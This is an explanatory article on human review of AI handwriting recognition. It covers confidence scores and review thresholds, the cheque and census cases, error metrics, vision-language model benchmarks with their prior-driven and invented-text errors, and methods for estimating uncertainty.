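# When a human should check an AI's uncertain output, and who is liable for the errors: the case of handwriting recognition

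## What it means to put a human reviewer in the loop

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person must approve or correct its output before it takes effect. Organisations use this arrangement when a system is accurate enough to be useful but still makes enough errors to do harm. Checking everything is expensive, so people usually review only the output marked as doubtful, and the rest is accepted unchecked. Handwriting recognition, the conversion of images of handwriting into text by machine, has worked this way since the 1990s. Postal services, banks and census offices have used it on a very large scale and published figures on its performance.

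### A $300 cheque posted as $3,000

*I wrote a check for $300*, an entry on the customer help site of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, concerns a cheque that the bank posted as $3,000. The regulator says that someone may have altered the cheque or the bank may have encoded the amount wrongly. A machine could cause the second kind of error by reading a flourish after the last zero as another zero.

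Several people could have stopped that payment. The engineers who built the reader could have made it compare the cheque's amount in numerals with its amount in words. The manager who decided which readings a clerk should see could have asked for more caution with large sums. The clerk, if the cheque reached one, could have looked at the image and typed 300. A colleague who samples finished work could have noticed that stray zeros kept appearing. After that, only the customer could catch the error, by checking a bank statement and complaining before a deadline that varies by bank and state.

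Comparing the two amounts seems to take the least effort of these safeguards, but it is less reliable when the reader is a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Such a model may infer one amount from the other. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 124 cheques on which the numerals and the words differed. GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 9.7% of them and Claude for 4.0%. When the researchers blacked out only the numerals, the shares rose to 71.0% and 52.4%. Matching amounts don't prove that the model copied one from the other, as the researchers point out, but a check for mismatches won't flag them.

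Rejecting impossible amounts would not have helped either, because $3,000 is a possible amount. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) built 10,000 artificial cheque amounts from real handwritten digits, using one person's handwriting for each amount. Her best classifier misread 0.83% of single digits but 3.32% of the amounts, since one misread digit makes the whole amount wrong. Only six of those 332 misread amounts were invalid, because they began with an unnecessary zero. Checking for invalid numbers would catch far more errors in US postal codes, where fewer than half of the five-digit combinations are in use and about half of the misread codes did not exist. Every classifier she tested also read cheque amounts as too high on average, which puts the person who wrote the cheque at risk of an overdraft.

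### Five steps from the page to the payment

The machine reads the handwriting and estimates how uncertain its reading is. A rule then accepts the reading or flags it for a person to check, and the result takes effect and is logged. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004) describes a system that did all of this for 152 million forms.

Handwriting recognition software reads a document one field at a time, where a field is a single item such as a date, a name or an amount. The census software proposed several candidates for each character, then used context and a dictionary to choose among them.

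The system's estimate of its doubt takes the form of a confidence score, a number attached to an output to say how likely it is to be right. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, show one way to get such a number. Their cheque reader gives every possible reading a penalty p, small when the shapes look like well-formed characters, and picks the reading with the smallest. The score is then:

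confidence = e^(−p of the best reading) ÷ sum of e^(−p) over all readings

Suppose the penalties are 0.5 for "3,000", 0.9 for "300" and 3.0 for "8,000". The machine picks 3,000, the reading with the lowest penalty, and its confidence is 0.607 ÷ 1.063, or 57%.

The rule compares that score with a threshold and flags any output below it for review by a person. With a threshold of 95%, the reading of 3,000 at 57% is flagged. The same wrong reading at 98% would go straight to payment, so the rule catches errors only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, which may not be the case. On a wider set of 243 cheques, about half of them with one amount missing from the dataset's labels, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's confidence in the numerals averaged 94.9 out of 100 where its two amounts matched, against 83.7 overall. Claude's confidence was lower where its amounts matched, averaging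 65.2 against 75.9 overall.

Rules for sending output to a reviewer can use more than the score. In the 2000 census, a number also went to a person if it fell outside an expected range, according to the data publisher Social Explorer. A rule can also depend on the sum at stake, which is reasonable, but errors in small sums may then go uncorrected. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray* describes Citizens Bank customers who did not get full credit for their deposits after a scanner misread the deposit slip or the cheques, or after the totals failed to match. From 2008 to 2013, the bank left a discrepancy alone if it was less than $50, later $25, as BankersOnline's *Citizens Financial penalized for unadjusted deposit errors* reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered the bank to refund about $11 million. A more accurate scanner would have reduced the number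 of errors, but the harm came from a rule under which nobody reviewed the small ones that remained.

For each flagged census field, an operator saw a "snippet", an image of that part of the form, and typed in the whole field. Operators followed keying rules for awkward cases, such as filling the field with eights if they could not make out a number. The machine accepted 78.9% of the handwritten fields by itself, and 99.6% of those were right. The operators, who got most of the messy fields, were right on more than 97.8% of theirs. Weighting the two figures by their shares gives 0.789 × 99.6 + 0.211 × 97.8, or 99.2%, close to the 99.3% that evaluators measured for the two combined. The U.S. Census Bureau notes that the machine had read many of the flagged fields correctly.

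The result then takes effect, and the bank debits the account or the post office sends the letter to another city. A useful log records the image, the machine's reading and score, and the reviewer's name and correction. Without these, nobody can later work out which step caused an error, such as 300 becoming 3,000. The OCC advises a bank to correct the account and notify the paying bank if the mistake was an encoding error, but the bank can establish that only if it kept the records.

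### Provider, deployer, reviewer and the person affected

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The reviewer checks an output, and the person affected bears the result, here the customer who is $2,700 short. European law gives providers and deployers different duties. The distinction also matters in practice, because the provider knows how the system produces the score, while the deployer knows what a wrong amount costs and normally picks the threshold.

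Real arrangements can involve more organisations than this. In 2000 Lockheed Martin supplied the scanning, recognition and keying equipment, and a second contractor, TRW, supplied the staff for three of the four processing centres. The Census Bureau was the deployer and ran the fourth centre itself. Its contracts required the machine to get 98% of alphabetic fields and 98.5% of numeric fields right, and operators keying from images to reach 96.5%. The reviewers may not work for the deployer. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes a service in which the customer's own workforce or a partner's reviews data taken from documents before a business uses it. The service keeps statistics for each task and each reviewer.

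The person affected may not be the one who did the writing. In the census, for example, the population counts determined how seats in Congress and more than $100 billion in federal funds were distributed.

### Approval, review of flagged outputs, and monitoring

People use "human oversight" to describe three different arrangements. In the first, a person must approve every output. In the second, a person reviews only flagged outputs, and the rest take effect unseen. In the third, outputs take effect without waiting for approval, while people monitor the whole system through samples and error rates and step in when its performance drifts. The first arrangement puts a human in the loop for every output, the second only for flagged outputs, and the third for none.

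The 2000 census combined three kinds of human review. Check-box questions that allowed more than one answer went to an operator regardless of the machine's confidence. Other fields went to an operator only when that confidence was low. Quality staff also sampled the finished data, including fields the machine had accepted.

Having people approve every output is rare at this scale because of the labor it would take. The US Postal Service employs people to read the addresses that its sorting machines can't. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) puts their load at about 2.3 million images a day. They process around 900 images an hour, according to an undated USPS account, with some 3.5 seconds to look, type and move on. At that pace, the daily load takes about 2,600 hours. If those images are roughly the 1% of the mail that machines fail to read, approving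 every address by hand would take about 256,000 hours a day, or 32,000 people on eight-hour shifts.

Reviewing only flagged outputs avoids the expense of reviewing everything, but it misses every error the machine made with high confidence. Monitoring can find these errors, but usually after the payment has gone through. It can still protect later customers if someone has the authority to change the threshold for flagging or switch the machine off.

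### Counting the errors

Two measures recur wherever people compare handwriting readers. The character error rate (CER) is the number of characters inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same measure counted in words. Suppose the correct line and the machine's version are these:

- Pay Ann Moss 300 dollars
- Pay An Mass 3000 dollars

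The correct line has 24 characters, counting spaces. The machine dropped an "n", replaced an "o" with an "a" and added a zero, so the CER is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%. Three of the five words are wrong, which makes the WER 60%. One wrong character makes the whole word wrong, so the WER is usually well above the CER. On 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* reports a CER of 1.67% and a WER of 4.42% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a misplaced comma counted as an error.

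Neither measure accounts for how much harm an error does. The missing "n" and the extra zero count equally in the CER, though the first is a blemish and the second takes $2,700 out of somebody's account. Surrounding text also helps least with numbers. A reader that knows English can guess a half-legible "dollars", but, as Generative History observes, it cannot tell whether the writer meant 1765 or 1766 unless the document runs in sequence. For payments and forms, the share of fields that contain an error is therefore usually a more useful measure.

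### Why handwriting makes a good test case

A reviewer who doubts a transcribed "3,000" can check it against the original page, and so can an auditor a year later. Much of what AI systems now write or do has no such original to check against. Transcription errors can also be counted, because two careful people will mostly agree on the correct text.

Handwriting recognition offers a long record to learn from. In the late 1980s, the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help build a collection of handwriting for testing automatic readers. Wagstaff recounts that the institute gathered samples from thousands of census staff and 500 high school students. The Postal Service opened its first remote encoding centre, where operators type addresses from images, in 1994. By the late 1990s it had 55 of them, and machines could read fewer than half of the addresses.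 Machines now read about 99%, and only the Salt Lake City centre has remained open since 2014. Operators keyed 19 billion images in 1997 and 1.2 billion a year by the time of a later USPS report. In banking, the reader that Le Cun and colleagues built went into service in June 1996. On a test set of business and personal cheques, it got 50% right and 1% wrong and rejected the other 49%, so about one in fifty of the amounts it accepted was wrong. They judged this economically viable. The 2000 census was the first in which the Bureau used high-speed character recognition on handwritten answers.

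A reviewer cannot settle every question by looking at the page, however. Evaluators of the 2000 census did not count some of the operators' apparent mistakes as keying errors, because the handwriting was ambiguous and nobody could tell what the respondent had intended. Even clear writing can be wrong. In the OCC's *I wrote a check for $89 but incorrectly wrote out the amount*, a customer had written "eight-hundred and ninety dollars" in words, and the bank paid $890. Words legally take precedence over numerals, so neither a machine that read that cheque as 890 nor a reviewer who approved the reading would have made an error.

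## How accurately machines read handwriting, and which mistakes they make

How accurately a machine reads handwriting depends mostly on the pages. In recent tests, the best model got under 2% of characters wrong on English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, but about 24% wrong on a mixed set of mostly Chinese pages. Vision-language models often make plausible errors, which a person who sees only the transcription has no reason to doubt.

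### Old English letters and records

The historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy measured Gemini 3 Pro's CER of 1.67% in a test that Humphries described in his newsletter, Generative History. They chose 50 letters, legal papers, minutes and journals, totaling about 10,000 words, and had the model transcribe each one ten times. They looked for documents unlikely to be in its training data, but couldn't be sure, because Google doesn't publish what that data contains.

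Leaving capitals and punctuation out of this strict count lowers the CER to 0.69% and the WER from 4.42% to 1.33%. For comparison, Humphries cites a 1980s study of people copying typewritten text, in which experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong and novices 3.2%. Other models from late 2025 did worse on his documents. Claude Opus 4.5 had a strict CER of 4.28% and OpenAI's model had one of 16.81%.

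Fifty documents in one language are a small sample. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (2025), a blog post by a researcher in the field, criticises a similar claim by the scholar Dan Cohen, who tested Gemini 3 on three documents. The researcher objects that such letters may have been in the training data, and notes that the archive holding one of them had put a detailed summary online. Humphries's sample is larger and more varied than Cohen's, but he warns that the model may do worse on other people's documents. One of his readers replied that Gemini sometimes skips whole lines.

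### A harder mix of pages

*WILDHANDBENCH* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports much less favourable results. It tested 18 models on 500 handwritten pages, including medical notes, business documents, letters, poems, tables and formulas. People also transcribed the pages.

| | Text error (lower is better) | Table score | Formula score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best model) | 24.32 | 60.44 | 79.42 | 71.85 |
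| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.30 | 52.27 | 74.11 | 57.70 |
| People | 30.08 | 74.78 | 86.56 | 77.09 |

The text error is close to a CER: the number of character edits that would correct the transcription, relative to its length. The table score covers both the layout of a table and its contents, and the formula score compares the formulas as they look on the page. The overall score is then:

overall = [(100 − text error) + table score + formula score] ÷ 3

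Tables and formulas make up 27% of the pages but two-thirds of the score, so a score of 71.85 doesn't mean that the model got 72% of the characters right. People's lead comes entirely from tables and formulas, and the best model beat them on running text.

Even there, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was more than ten times its predecessor's on Humphries's documents. Two-thirds of the WildHandBench pages are in simplified Chinese and only 29% are in English, and the pages include calligraphy and poor images. The scoring also differs. Humphries standardized spacing and quotation marks before counting errors, while Zhang and colleagues left the models' output almost unchanged, so a harmless difference in layout could count as a mistake. The two results aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributes to the gap.

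People could also score higher than these participants, who read each page once and without help. All of them were native Chinese speakers, which may have lowered their scores on the English pages.

Accuracy depends heavily on the script, as results for Urdu show. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) tested six systems on 2,465 lines of Urdu in Nastaliq, a cursive script that slopes across the line and has no clear boundaries between characters. Without special training for the task, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a CER of 17.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 had one of 26.6%. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues, 2026) reports a CER of 6.7% on a different set of Urdu handwriting, using a fairly small network trained on samples from that set. The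 two sets may not be equally hard, but an organisation with thousands of similar pages shouldn't assume that the largest general model will read them best.

### Errors that come from the language

WildHandBench includes a hospital note in which a doctor diagnosed acute mesenteric lymphadenitis, acute enteritis and terminal ileitis. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the third diagnosis right but replaced the first two with colonic diverticulitis and colonic polyps. Instead of the doctor's instruction to keep taking the oral medicine, the model wrote a drug name and a dose of 50 mg three times a day. A person who read the same note wrote question marks in place of most of the diagnosis.

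Vision-language models can make prior-driven errors, in which they write what is likely in the language instead of what is on the page. These models transcribe piece by piece, choosing each piece based partly on the image and partly on what usually follows the words so far. Knowledge of the language helps them read unclear strokes, which is one reason they read so well, but it can also override what the page shows. In Humphries's test, 61% of Gemini's errors made the text more probable, usually by modernising the spelling, capitals or punctuation.

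Zhang and colleagues count such errors with the help of a second language model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They line up each transcription with the correct text and keep only the passages that differ. The second model then rates how surprising it finds each version, a quantity called perplexity. If the wrong version is less surprising than the right one, the error counts as prior-driven. Text with no counterpart on the page always counts. The rate is then:

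prior-driven error rate = characters in prior-driven wrong passages ÷ characters in all wrong passages

If the page has the old spelling "Mooss", a model that writes "Moose" has probably made a prior-driven error, replacing what is written with a more familiar word. A model that writes "Mcoss" has confused two similar shapes. If a transcription had one mistake of each kind, 50% of its errors would be prior-driven.

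On this measure, 63% to 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, against 49% of people's. Each figure averages the rates for text, tables and formulas, and the gap overstates the difference on ordinary writing. On running text alone, people's rate was 67%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 71%, and eight of the 18 models had a lower rate than people. The overall gap comes from tables, where people's rate was 34%, and from formulas, where it was 46% and every model's was above 87%. The researchers suspect that the formula figures are inflated, because models write formulas in notation so regular that even a harmless variation can look "likelier".

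A low rate also doesn't mean that a model makes few errors, because the rate is only the share of its errors that are prior-driven. A model with eight prior-driven errors out of ten has a higher rate than one with 65 out of 100, but it is much more accurate. GLM-OCR, a small specialised model, had the lowest rate in the test, 63%, but scored only 54 overall.

### Clear text that models rewrite

With messy handwriting, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to recognise a word or replaced it with one it predicted. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using print. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary web text and rendered it as sharp page images. An accurate transcription would keep misspellings such as "prbolem". On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of general vision-language models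 by up to 6.9 percentage points, but raised that of traditional recognisers, which work character by character, by less than 0.8.

The model olmOCR-2 had the strongest tendency to correct spelling. It restored the normal spelling in 59% of the scrambled words it got wrong, but it got only 4.8% of scrambled words wrong, so it "corrected" about 3% of them overall. Errors also spread to unaltered words on the page, where Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well as the traditional recognisers and restored none of the scrambled words to their normal spelling, which suggests that a vision-language model needn't do so.

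*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with Ancient Greek and Arabic. Heavily altering the characters raised the CER of five vision-language models by 11 to 42 percentage points, and the CER of two traditional recognisers by 3 to 6. The researchers caution that the models may simply perform badly on unfamiliar strings of letters. The restored spellings that Lee and colleagues counted are more direct evidence of rewriting.

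Models can also add text. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested models on typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from poor microfilm. If a model accepted instructions, they told it to mark unreadable text as illegible and to invent nothing. On an area with no readable text, most of the models they compared still wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model. In lists of names, some models added people who weren't on the page. Others swapped one person or country for another, usually where the type was clear.

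Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but no rates, and they used only models that could run on their own computers. Humphries found no invented passages in his ten runs of Gemini 3 Pro. Such passages are therefore not inevitable, but a good result with one model on one archive is weak evidence about other models or archives.

### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

Typing errors tend to be easy to spot. Humphries cites research in which 68% of them were slips of the finger, such as hitting the key next to the right one, and these often leave something that isn't a word. A prior-driven error, by contrast, usually leaves a correctly spelled word that fits the sentence, so neither a spelling checker nor a person skimming for oddities will catch it. Someone has to compare the transcription with the image to find it.

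Even then, the reviewer may expect the same word the model produced. Anyone who knows English expects "Moose" too, and in WildHandBench, people's misreadings of running text came from such expectations nearly as often as Gemini's did. A model's explanations can also mislead the reviewer. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* describes how Gemini marked the word "transmitted" in one of Cohen's letters as crossed out when it wasn't. Gemini then added a note about why the writer had probably deleted the word, which made the error look like careful scholarship.

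Comparing several models' readings exposes many of these errors, but not the ones the models share. In Humphries's follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), three models made the same mistake on 33 of about 10,000 words. In about a third of these, the models corrected the writer's spelling, such as changing "Mooss" to "Moose". Three were misread dates or numbers.

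### From wrong characters to wrong fields

A simple formula turns a CER into a rate of wrong fields. If a machine gets each character wrong with probability c, and the errors are independent of each other, a field of n characters is wrong with probability:

field error rate = 1 − (1 − c)^n

A machine that makes one error per 100 characters will get an eight-digit number wrong 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99^8). The table gives other cases, including the two character error rates from Humphries's test.

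| CER | 4 characters | 8 characters | 16 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.69% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 1.67% | 6.5% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

To get 99% of eight-digit numbers right, the machine can misread only about one digit in 800. At a character error rate of 1%, a form with 20 eight-character fields has an 80% chance of containing at least one error.

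Real errors aren't fully independent, because a smudge or hurried handwriting spoils several characters at once. With 1% of digits wrong, the share of eight-digit numbers containing an error could range from 1%, if every bad number had all eight digits wrong, to 8%, if each had only one. The formula's 7.7% is therefore near the worst case and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Humphries's results show this clustering. At a CER of 1.67%, independent errors would spoil about 8% of five-letter words, but his strict WER was 4.42%.

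The formula fits Wagstaff's artificial cheque amounts better. Her best classifier misread 0.83% of digits, for which the formula gives an error rate of 3.3% on four-digit amounts, in line with the share that the classifier got wrong. But her amounts are made up of separately written digits, which lack some of the joined strokes and smudges that make errors cluster on a real cheque.

The formula may also understate the errors in an account number if the CER comes from a letter or a diary, because surrounding text helps least with numbers.

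### What an average hides

Names and numbers accounted for 6% of Gemini's errors in Humphries's test, but the error rate for names and numbers depends on how many the documents contained. A WER of 4.42% means about 442 wrong words in 10,000, and 6% of those is about 27. If those 10,000 words included 500 names and numbers, more than 5% of the names and numbers would be wrong, which is worse than the average for all words. A buyer who cares about dates and amounts therefore needs to measure the error rate for them separately.

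Misreading a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg on a page of 2,000 characters raises the character error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. But many harmless errors can give a readable text a high error rate. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* gives the example "the hardest problem in digtial humaities has finolly beeen sol ved", in which about half the words are wrong but the meaning is plain.

Averages over pages have a similar weakness. On the Uruguayan archive, the model Qwen 3.6 had a median CER of 1.72%, so it read half the pages at least that well. Its mean CER was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages, such as by leaving out large parts of the text or repeating text. Someone who sees only the median won't expect a page with half its text missing.

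In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) test how models read handwritten Indian prescriptions. They argue that inventing a drug and misreading a legible dose are different dangers, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. They therefore compare models field by field and report correctness, hallucination, engagement and robustness separately. No model came first on all four, so a clinic would have to decide which kind of error it most wants to avoid before choosing one.

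A safeguard can also discard good readings, as it did in a much weaker system. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tests small language models that run on the user's own device and pick out medicines from text that a separate recogniser has read. On 27 images of handwritten prescriptions with 45 medicines to find, one model recovered one medicine and another recovered three. The second had produced 11 names that were right or nearly right, but a check for an exact match with the recogniser's text removed seven of them. Loosening the check raised the number of medicines recovered from three to seven and the number of unsafe outputs from six to seven. Larger models may do far better, but they face the same trade-off between losing right answers and letting through wrong ones.

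### Illegible writing and faulty answer keys

Some handwriting can't be read with certainty. WildHandBench masked the characters that nobody could identify so that they wouldn't affect the scores, but documents in a real office don't have these characters masked.

People often wrote question marks for the hard characters that remained, while the general models tended to guess, despite instructions to transcribe "without guessing or inferring". The text error counts a question mark as one wrong character, the same as a wrong guess, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right adds only 0.7 errors on average. This may partly explain why Gemini outscored people on running text. For a nurse who has to act on the note, though, a question mark is far more useful than a wrong guess, because it shows which word to ask about.

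Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of the 2,465 Urdu lines, and Yaqoob and colleagues found those five images unusually hard even for a fluent reader. But the model got about a quarter of the characters wrong in the lines it did transcribe, so it declined far too rarely for its refusals to warn users of errors. Instead of declining, InternVL3.5-8B wrote fluent, grammatical Urdu that had nothing to do with the image. Its CER was 106%, compared with the 100% that an empty transcription would have scored.

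Where a page is damaged, more than one transcription may be defensible. A transcriber who can see only "pow" might write "pow", "pow[er]" or "[illegible]". Humphries found that differences like these, together with page numbers, made up another third of the 33 errors that his three models shared. A project has to choose one convention before it can count errors.

The reference transcriptions used to measure accuracy also contain mistakes. Al-azzawi and colleagues looked for them in six collections of handwriting in Arabic script. They trained a recognition model on each collection and had people inspect the lines where its output differed from the reference by more than 25% of the characters. In the test portion of Muharaf, a set of historical Arabic manuscripts, 126 of 1,334 lines (9.4%) were faulty. Only nine had the wrong text. Most were in another script, badly cropped, or not text at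 all, such as stamps and signatures. Removing the faulty lines cut the same model's measured character error rate (CER) from 10.1% to 8.5%. On two cleaner collections, the CER fell by 0.3 percentage points or less.

Mistakes in the reference transcriptions matter more as machines improve. If 0.5% of the characters in a reference are wrong, a perfect reader will appear to have a CER of about 0.5%, not far below the 0.69% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved. Mistakes in the references can also favour the machine. The people who prepared the WildHandBench references could see transcriptions by three models while they worked. A second person checked every page, but if both accepted a plausible misreading, it would count as correct and the true reading would count as an error.

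## How a system estimates that a reading may be wrong

A system that sends only doubtful readings to a person has to estimate which ones are doubtful. Some evidence comes from the model that read the text, such as the probabilities it assigned to its output or the variation between repeated runs. Other evidence comes from a second model, the quality of the image, or rules the text should satisfy. In tests on business documents, the reading model's signals worked badly on their own. Scores that added outside evidence worked much better, but some errors show up in none of these signals.

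### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the readings are right, so that nine in ten readings scored 90% are correct. It ranks well if right readings score higher than wrong ones, even if the scores are not calibrated.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins with similar confidence, compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

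ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a system reads 100 dates. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 95%, and 45 of those (90%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 75%, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 15 percentage points. Because the two groups are the same size, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the gaps, which is 10 points, or 0.10.

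The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right readings score 99%, 95% and 80%, and two wrong ones score 90% and 60%, the right reading scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

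A machine that gets 80% of its readings right and scores every one of them at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores are useless for choosing what to review. If it instead scored every correct reading at 99% and every wrong one at 98%, its AUROC would be 1, and reviewing everything below 98.5% would catch every error. But anyone who took the 98% as a probability would be badly misled, because all the readings with that score would be wrong. Real scores can also do better on one measure and worse on the other. When Tao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a set of factual questions, its stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than a measure based on repeated answers (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.71) but had a much larger calibration error (0.32 against 0.13).

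Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A developer can take a sample of outputs with known answers and replace each score with the observed accuracy of outputs with similar scores. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, did this for a score that predicts whether a model has extracted an invoice field correctly. The ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.034, while the AUROC went from 0.928 to 0.926. The AUROC barely changed because the method, isotonic regression, can merge neighbouring scores but never reverses their order. For the same reason, it can't fix a score that ranks outputs badly.

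### Token probabilities

A vision-language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits, and it computes a probability for each token as it goes. The 1990s cheque reader compared complete readings of an amount. With a vision-language model, the system usually has to combine the token probabilities into one score. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use their geometric mean:

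confidence = e^[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the answer. Multiplying them would make every long answer look doubtful. Taking the geometric mean avoids that, but it can hide one bad token. Suppose a model reads an eight-digit account number one digit at a time and assigns a probability of 0.99 to seven digits and 0.5 to the other. The geometric mean is 0.91, so the number passes a 90% threshold even though one digit has only an even chance of being right. The product of the probabilities is 0.47, which is a much better guide to whether the whole number is right.

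Kumar's results suggest that averaging wastes information. On his invoice fields, the mean log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.705, while a classifier trained on the mean, minimum, spread and similar statistics reached 0.880. Some of that gain may have come from the classifier's other inputs, which were the type of field and the probabilities from a second reading of the document.

Token probabilities are least useful for detecting prior-driven errors. The probability of "Moose" depends on both the image and the model's knowledge of English, and the two contributions can't be separated from the probability alone. Most of the models' errors in WildHandBench were prior-driven, and the models probably gave the wrong text a high probability, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this. Karamolegkou and colleagues examined individual tokens in transcriptions of printed Greek and Arabic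 and found that similar-looking errors can depend on the image to different degrees.

There is also a practical obstacle. Tao and colleagues note that companies selling access to their models typically don't release the token probabilities.

### Asking the model, once or several times

A developer who can't see the probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, used a prompt that requested a whole number from 0 to 100 beside each extracted value. The answers tended to cluster near the top of the scale. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mistook a document's print time for its date of issue, with a stated confidence of 94%.

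A model's verbal expressions of uncertainty are no better than its stated numbers at showing which answers are likely to be wrong. Tao and colleagues converted expressions such as "probably" into scores, and on the same factual questions GPT-5-mini's wording had an AUROC of only 0.54. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised this to 0.60, still below the 0.74 for its stated number. Yao and colleagues told two small open models to answer "I don't know" if they were unsure. One, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost never did, although more than half of its answers were wrong.

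Another method is to have the system transcribe the same page several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compare the answers. If four runs out of five give 3,000 and one gives 300, the score for 3,000 is 80%. For longer text, Yao and colleagues compare the answer with each sampled transcription character by character and average the similarity.

Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, applied the idea to a medieval English court roll in abbreviated Latin. He had Claude 3.7 Sonnet transcribe each passage twice and marked a line as unclear if the two versions differed in more than about 5% of their characters. He also marked lines where both versions differed greatly from an older recogniser's text. He used the marks to keep doubtful lines out of the training data for a new recogniser. His work shows that the method is practical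 for handwriting, but not how well it finds errors, because he doesn't report how many marked lines were wrong.

Running the model several times exposes errors that change from run to run, but misses errors that it makes every time. Jin and colleagues found that many errors in business documents were repeated in every run. Agreement among five runs had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73, no better overall than the model's stated confidence, which needs only one run. Kumar adds that agreement among five runs has only six possible scores, from zero to five, which is too few to sort thousands of fields.

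### Probes inside the model

A model's internal state may contain evidence of error that its output doesn't show. Each layer of a vision-language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token the model writes. Yao and colleagues train probes, small classifiers that use these numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

Researchers first collect answers that they can mark as right or wrong. For each answer, they average the hidden states of its tokens at each layer, and they train a separate probe on each layer. They keep the five probes that do best on held-out examples and combine their predictions by vote. The probes use numbers the model has already computed, so the model doesn't have to run a second time.

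The table gives the share of answers that each method handled correctly, either by accepting a correct answer or by withholding a wrong one. The questions were about text in photographs, documents, charts and videos.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Token probabilities | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Repeated samples | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| A model trained to judge the answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
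| Probes on hidden states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probes beat every other method here, but only narrowly with Gemma. Repeated samples also did fairly well with Gemma, so their poor results on OCBC's documents may not hold for every model and task.

The probes' advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar material. With each of two models, Yao and colleagues trained the hidden-state probes on each of four datasets in turn and tested them on the other three. The probes beat repeated samples in only one of the eight comparisons, when they used Qwen and were trained on the most varied dataset. A probe trained on typed forms might therefore do badly on handwritten letters. Probes also need access to a model's internals, so a customer who can only send pages to a commercial service cannot use them.

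### Comparing different models

If two models disagree about a word, at least one of them is wrong. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, turn this into a score by measuring how similar each pair of readings is:

similarity = 1 − (character edits between the two readings ÷ length of the longer reading)

"Mooss" and "Moose" differ in one of five characters, so their similarity is 0.8. The method calculates an entropy from such similarities, a measure of spread that is low when the models' readings agree. It assumes that correct readings tend to agree, since a page normally has one correct text, while wrong readings tend to differ from one another.

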